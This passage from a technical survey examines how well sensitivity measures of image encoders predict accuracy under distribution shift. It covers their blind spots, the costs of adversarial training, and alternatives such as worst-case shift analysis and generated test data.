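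Mahbub and Biswas also use STAMP as an alarm for models that are likely to fail on VinDr. They report no false alarms when they define failure as an AUROC below 82.1% or a stricter cut-off. But to use such an alarm, a hospital has to know which STAMP score corresponds to an unacceptable AUROC on its own patients. That score depends on how hard the shift is, which the hospital can't learn from source images.

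## What do sensitivity measures miss, and what can replace them?

A model can have low sensitivity and still be inaccurate after a shift. Its encoder may ignore relevant features, the perturbation set may leave out the shift that occurs, the classifier may rely on a stable but misleading cue, or the labels may change while the images stay the same. Lowering a model's sensitivity also has drawbacks. Some alternatives require the developer to specify which shifts to consider, but they also need a task and labelled data.

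### An encoder that ignores its input

An encoder that gives every image the representation (0, 0) has an AS score of zero, the lowest possible. A linear head on this encoder gives every image the same class scores, so its accuracy with ten equally common classes is 10%. Milder versions of this failure are realistic. An encoder that smooths away small details could be very stable and work well for detecting enlarged hearts, but be useless for finding small nodules.

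The best reply is to measure stability together with the variation between different images. STAMP does this, and its results on X-rays were poor when Mahbub and Biswas used stability alone. Another option is to require the representation to move by at least some minimum amount. Gillis and Spadon (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, describe methods that train an encoder g to satisfy approximately

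a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖,

where a and b are positive constants. The upper limit restricts sensitivity, and the lower limit rules out the constant encoder, because different images must get different representations.

Neither remedy shows whether the encoder has kept the right differences, which depends on the task. An encoder that recorded only the brightness of each X-ray would still show plenty of variation between patients. The two-sided condition has the opposite problem, because it makes the encoder preserve scanner noise along with signs of disease.

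### The perturbation set is a guess about the shift

Stability to pixel noise is weak evidence of stability to a new camera angle, because even a tiny camera movement can take an image far outside the perturbation set. If a row of black pixels contains one white pixel, a slight camera movement can shift the white pixel by one place. Two pixels then change by 1, the full range from black to white, while the per-pixel bounds in the experiments described earlier were about 0.06 or less. A new camera angle changes an image much more.

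Models that respond similarly to small input changes can respond differently to a real shift. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) compares models trained on different subsets of the input features. Their performance declined similarly under input perturbations, but their outputs diverged systematically on data from another period, though the models remained accurate.

Adding rotations and changes of viewpoint to a sensitivity measure's perturbation set is worthwhile, but the developer then has to guess which changes will matter, and the measure was supposed to avoid that guess.

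### A misleading cue can be stable

Suppose a classifier for Waterbirds uses only the background and labels every bird over water a waterbird. Changing each pixel by 1/255 can't turn a forest into a lake, so its predictions are stable under such changes. But it is right on 95% of the training images and only half of the test images, and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

The best reply is that the classifier head may be at fault. If the encoder also represents the bird, a user can refit the head on balanced data, which worked well on Waterbirds. The encoder's developer could also swap backgrounds and measure how far the representation moves. However, a large movement is a problem for identifying birds but necessary for identifying habitats, so the desired result depends on the user's task.

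### Labels can change while the images stay the same

In the earlier example of concept shift, two hospitals use different thresholds for an enlarged heart, say 50% and 55% of the chest's width. If their X-rays have the same distribution and 10% of patients fall between the two thresholds, a classifier that is perfect at the first hospital is wrong about 10% of patients at the second, but a sensitivity measure has the same value at both.

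Estimators that use unlabelled target images share this limitation too, so it is a reason to collect some target labels. The encoder may still be suitable, because the second hospital can fit a new head to its own labels.

### A probe can fail while the representation still holds the information

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) show how a head can fail on a frozen encoder. They trained over 2,000 probes to predict from a language model's internal representations whether its answers are correct. They scored each probe on how well it ranked the answers, with 1 for the best possible ranking and 0 for a random one.

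The table shows results for a small neural network probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The short-answer tests are question-answering tasks, and the long-answer tests are mostly summarization tasks.

| Probe's training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same data set as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many other data sets, from the same task and another | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other data set, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
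| Several data sets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One data set, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Every row uses the same language model and test questions. A sensitivity measure computed from the model's representations of those questions would therefore be the same in every row, even though the probe's score on short answers ranges from 0.26 to 0.63.

Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes worked well when trained and tested on the same distribution, so the representations still contained the information. They conclude that the relationship between representation and correctness had changed. This resembles the result on BREEDS, where retraining the last layer recovered much of the lost accuracy.

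The failure on long answers depends partly on how one measures correctness. For one long-answer data set, Stacey and colleagues used another language model's judgements both to train and to score the probe. Its score fell from 0.69 to 0.46 when the training data came from a different task, a much smaller relative loss. For short answers, the probability the model assigned to its answer scored 0.57 without any training, so a user who expects a large shift may do better without a probe.

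### What does lower sensitivity cost?

Adversarial training, the usual way to lower sensitivity, tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) calculates how much accuracy the best possible robust classifier must lose in a simplified problem. When changes to the input are bounded by ε in the L∞ norm, the worst-case loss of accuracy is proportional to ε². A classifier could therefore be robust to very small changes while losing almost no accuracy, but practical training methods rarely achieve this.

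A classifier can also become too stable, keeping its prediction when an image's correct label has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They changed the pixels of MNIST digits by up to 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 1, trying to make people see a different digit. One of their models was proven to classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of this size. Its predictions matched people's new labels on 63% of 100 digits altered by an algorithm, and on only 12% of 50 digits altered by hand. These results don't contradict the proof, which assumes that an altered digit keeps its old label.

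An algorithm altered digits by up to 0.4, and people then relabelled them. An ordinary network agreed with the people's labels 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five robust models.

This happens because pixel distance is a poor measure of meaning. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple can change a photograph by the same Euclidean distance as noise that people can't see, so no single bound separates harmless changes from important ones. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect distance measure is as hard as solving the task. If images with the same label were always closer together than images with different labels, copying the label of an image's nearest neighbour would always classify it correctly. The developer of a general-purpose encoder faces an even harder problem, because each downstream task has its own labels.

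These results are evidence against large bounds more than against low sensitivity. A bound of 0.4 is about 13 times the 8/255 common for photographs, although models trained with bounds below 0.1 were also more vulnerable than the ordinary network. The experiments tested the classifiers' decisions rather than their representations. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work on robust models that found it hard to make images with different labels produce nearly the same class scores. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but models trained with large bounds still did worse than the ordinary network.

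### Adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain why robustness to attack can conflict with robustness to natural shift. They analyse a linear model with weights θ. Some of its inputs are core features, which determine the answer, and the rest are spurious features, which only correlate with it. Under the worst attack of size ε, the squared error becomes

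(|y − θ · x| + ε‖θ‖)²,

where the norm of θ depends on the type of attack. For attacks bounded in Euclidean length, it is the Euclidean length of θ.

Suppose a spurious feature is an exact copy of a core feature in the source data. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then give the same predictions, but their lengths are 1 and 0.71. Adversarial training favours the shorter weights, (0.5, 0.5), because they split the prediction between the two features and an attacker has to spread the change over both. If the spurious feature stops matching the core feature after a shift, half of the prediction depends on a useless input.

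For L∞ attacks, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases, so splitting the weight brings no advantage. The spurious feature helps against these attacks only if its values have a larger scale than the core feature's.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, half of them trained against L2 attacks and half against L∞ attacks:

- On ImageNet-9, they compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on random backgrounds. Nine of the ten L2 networks lost more accuracy on random backgrounds than the ordinary networks did, as did five of the ten L∞ networks. A ResNet-50 trained against the strongest L2 attacks lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary one.
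- On Waterbirds, they fitted linear probes to the frozen encoders. The gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds was larger than for the ordinary encoder with all ten L2 encoders and six of the ten L∞ encoders.

The evidence is good for L2 training and weak for L∞ training. Moayeri and colleagues also found that the robust networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet. This did not happen on ImageNet-C, where the backgrounds stay the same. The ObjectNet result is less convincing, because a less accurate model usually keeps a smaller share anyway. If a shift divides the odds of a correct answer by five, a model with 80% accuracy keeps 56% of that accuracy, and a model with 50% accuracy keeps 33%.

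A misleading cue can make a model look more robust. When Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly, with colours that matched the labels, ordinarily trained networks became more accurate under attack, as long as the test images were tinted the same way. A developer who compared models by their robustness to attack could therefore choose the one that relied on the tint.

### Robust encoders were worse at flagging unfamiliar images

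A model that works badly on unfamiliar inputs is safer if it can flag them. Gillis and Spadon tested this ability in four networks with the same architecture, all trained on CIFAR-10, one ordinarily and three adversarially. The networks had to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. Without using labels, the researchers learned directions along which the representations of training images were close to zero, then flagged images whose representations extended far along them.

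This score had an AUROC of 0.839 with the ordinary encoder and 0.622, 0.577 and 0.509 with the robust encoders, the last of which is close to chance. The AUROC of the best detector that used class labels fell much less, from 0.946 to between 0.893 and 0.919. Clean accuracy was 95.0% for the ordinary network and 87.4% to 89.7% for the robust ones.

Gillis and Spadon attribute the decline to weaker features, because detection followed clean accuracy rather than adversarial robustness. Four networks are too few to establish this, and the label-free score didn't closely follow clean accuracy among the three robust ones. Whatever the cause, a developer who chooses an encoder for its low sensitivity should check that it can still flag unfamiliar images.

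### Finding the smallest harmful shift

One alternative is to ask how much the source data would have to change before the model's error became unacceptable. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, allow two kinds of change. An example can move from x to x′, as when noise corrupts an image, or its weight w can change from 1, as when some group becomes more common. The cost of changing one example is

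θ₁ w ‖x′ − x‖² + θ₂ (w ln w − w + 1),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the prices of moving and reweighting. The weights must average 1, and changing a label has an infinite cost. The stability score is the lowest average cost that raises the error to a chosen level r, so a higher score means a more stable model. One can compute it as follows:

1. Choose r, θ₁ and θ₂.
2. For each labelled source example, find the nearest input that the model would get wrong if the label stayed the same. Let d be the squared distance to it, with d = 0 if the model is already wrong.
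3. Set a reward h for each error. Move the example if the reward exceeds the cost, θ₁d. The net gain is G = max(h − θ₁d, 0).
4. Weight each example in proportion to exp(G / θ₂), so that cheap errors count for more.
5. Adjust h until the weighted error rate is r, then compute the average cost.

Suppose a model is wrong on one of 100 examples and r is 30%. If examples can't move, the misclassified one needs a weight of 30 and the others a weight of 0.707. With θ₂ = 1, the cost is 0.3 ln 30 + 0.7 ln 0.707, or about 0.78. If the weights can't change, 29 more examples have to move across the decision boundary. If the nearest 29 are each 0.5 away and θ₁ = 1, the cost is 29 × 0.5² / 100, or about 0.07.

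With reweighting alone, a model with 10% source error has a score of only 0.15. The score then depends only on r and the source error rate, so it ranks models exactly as source accuracy does. It adds information only if examples can also move, or if the loss also reflects the model's confidence.

Blanchet and colleagues tested networks that predict income in California. When their measure put only a small penalty on moving examples, an adversarially trained network was the most stable. When the penalty on reweighting examples was small, a network trained to give more weight to high-loss examples was. The choice of penalties therefore determines which model looks best, and the developer has to justify it.

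They also calculated a score for each input feature by allowing only that feature to change. The income models were notably sensitive to a feature recording whether a person was American Indian. One network had about 82% accuracy overall but 72% on the worst racial group. Adversarial training on this feature alone improved the worst group's accuracy more than the same training on all racial features. The score can therefore help choose a feature for adversarial training, but the income tests don't show whether it predicts accuracy in another state.

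For neural networks, step 2 requires the same kind of gradient search as the AS score, so it has the same risk of making a model look more stable than it is.

### Looking for the worst case within stated limits

A developer who knows how a shift might arise can describe it directly. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. Doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. Another hospital may have a different testing policy, which the developer represents by adding δ₀ to the log-odds of a test for healthy patients and δ₁ for sick ones. If both are 1, the testing rates rise to 50% and 88%.

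Without limits, the worst policy is to test every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no hospital would do. The developer therefore sets a maximum size for δ = (δ₀, δ₁). Thams and colleagues approximate the average loss under δ by

current loss + δ · s + ½ δᵀHδ,

where s and H describe how the loss begins to change as the policy changes. Both can be estimated from source data, and a standard algorithm then finds the worst δ within the limit. The approximation becomes less accurate as the shift grows.

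One test of this method used artificial images of faces and a model that classified gender. The shift could change how often attributes such as baldness or lipstick occurred in different groups. The worst shift found within the limit lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, compared with the method's prediction of 86.3%. In a typical run, this shift lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size.

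The method can cover some changes in P(y|x), such as when a new testing policy changes how likely a tested patient is to be ill. But the data must record the relevant attributes, and images with the same attributes must keep looking the same, so the method usually wouldn't cover a new scanner. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case estimate can give false confidence if the developer leaves out an important shift.

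### Generating test data for a stated shift

Reweighting works badly when the source has few examples of the kind that will become common after the shift. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) generates more of these examples. It trains a generative model on labelled test data, chooses a new distribution for some variables, such as age, and generates the other variables to match. It then measures the classifier's accuracy on the generated records.

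Van Breugel and colleagues tried this on tabular data about cancer patients, using data from the United States to predict how seven kinds of classifier would perform in the United Kingdom. The average error of the estimates was 0.023, compared with 0.258 for ordinary testing on American patients. Three methods that used unlabelled British records had errors of 0.201 to 0.249. The researchers suggest that those methods did badly because they rely on a classifier's probabilities, which suits neural networks better than the other classifiers commonly used on tabular data.

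The result is impressive, but the method used the distributions of certain variables among the British patients. It also assumes that the other variables, including the diagnosis, depend on these in the same way in both countries, and it leaves out concept shift. The generator can be unreliable where it has few real examples to learn from.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for use after deployment. Detecting a shift in the inputs doesn't show how it affects the model, so the method reproduces the observed shift on older data with known labels and measures performance there. The same shift can come from new kinds of customers or from a fault in the software that prepares the data, so the method models the two causes separately. In tests on real data with simulated faults, this generally improved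 estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help.

### Comparing the approaches

A hospital with a specific task and labelled X-rays can use these methods instead of a sensitivity measure, or alongside one. The developer of a general-purpose encoder usually has no such labels. They could apply the methods to a few example tasks, but the results would hold only for those tasks.

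| Approach | What one must know | What one obtains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of a representation | Unlabelled images and a perturbation set | How far the representation moves under those changes | Larger changes, lost information, misleading cues and changed labels |
| Sensitivity relative to variation between images | The same, or pairs of images that should get similar outputs | A ranking of models | Actual accuracy after the shift, and changed labels |
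| Smallest harmful shift | Labelled source data, an error threshold, and prices for moving and reweighting | The cheapest change that causes that error, and the examples involved | Whether that change will happen, and changed labels |
| Parametric robustness sets | Labelled source data with recorded attributes, which mechanisms may change, and by how much | The approximate worst loss within the limits, and the shift that causes it | Unrecorded attributes, and new-looking images with the same attributes |
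| Generated test data | Labelled source data and the new distribution of some variables | Estimated accuracy under that shift | Changes in how the other variables depend on these, and cases with very few source examples |
| Estimates from unlabelled target data | A trained classifier, target inputs and usually labelled source data | Estimated accuracy or a ranking of models | Changed labels, and often misleading cues |
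| Testing on labelled target data | A random sample of target inputs with correct labels | Accuracy on the target, with a margin of error | Later shifts, and groups too rare to appear in the sample |
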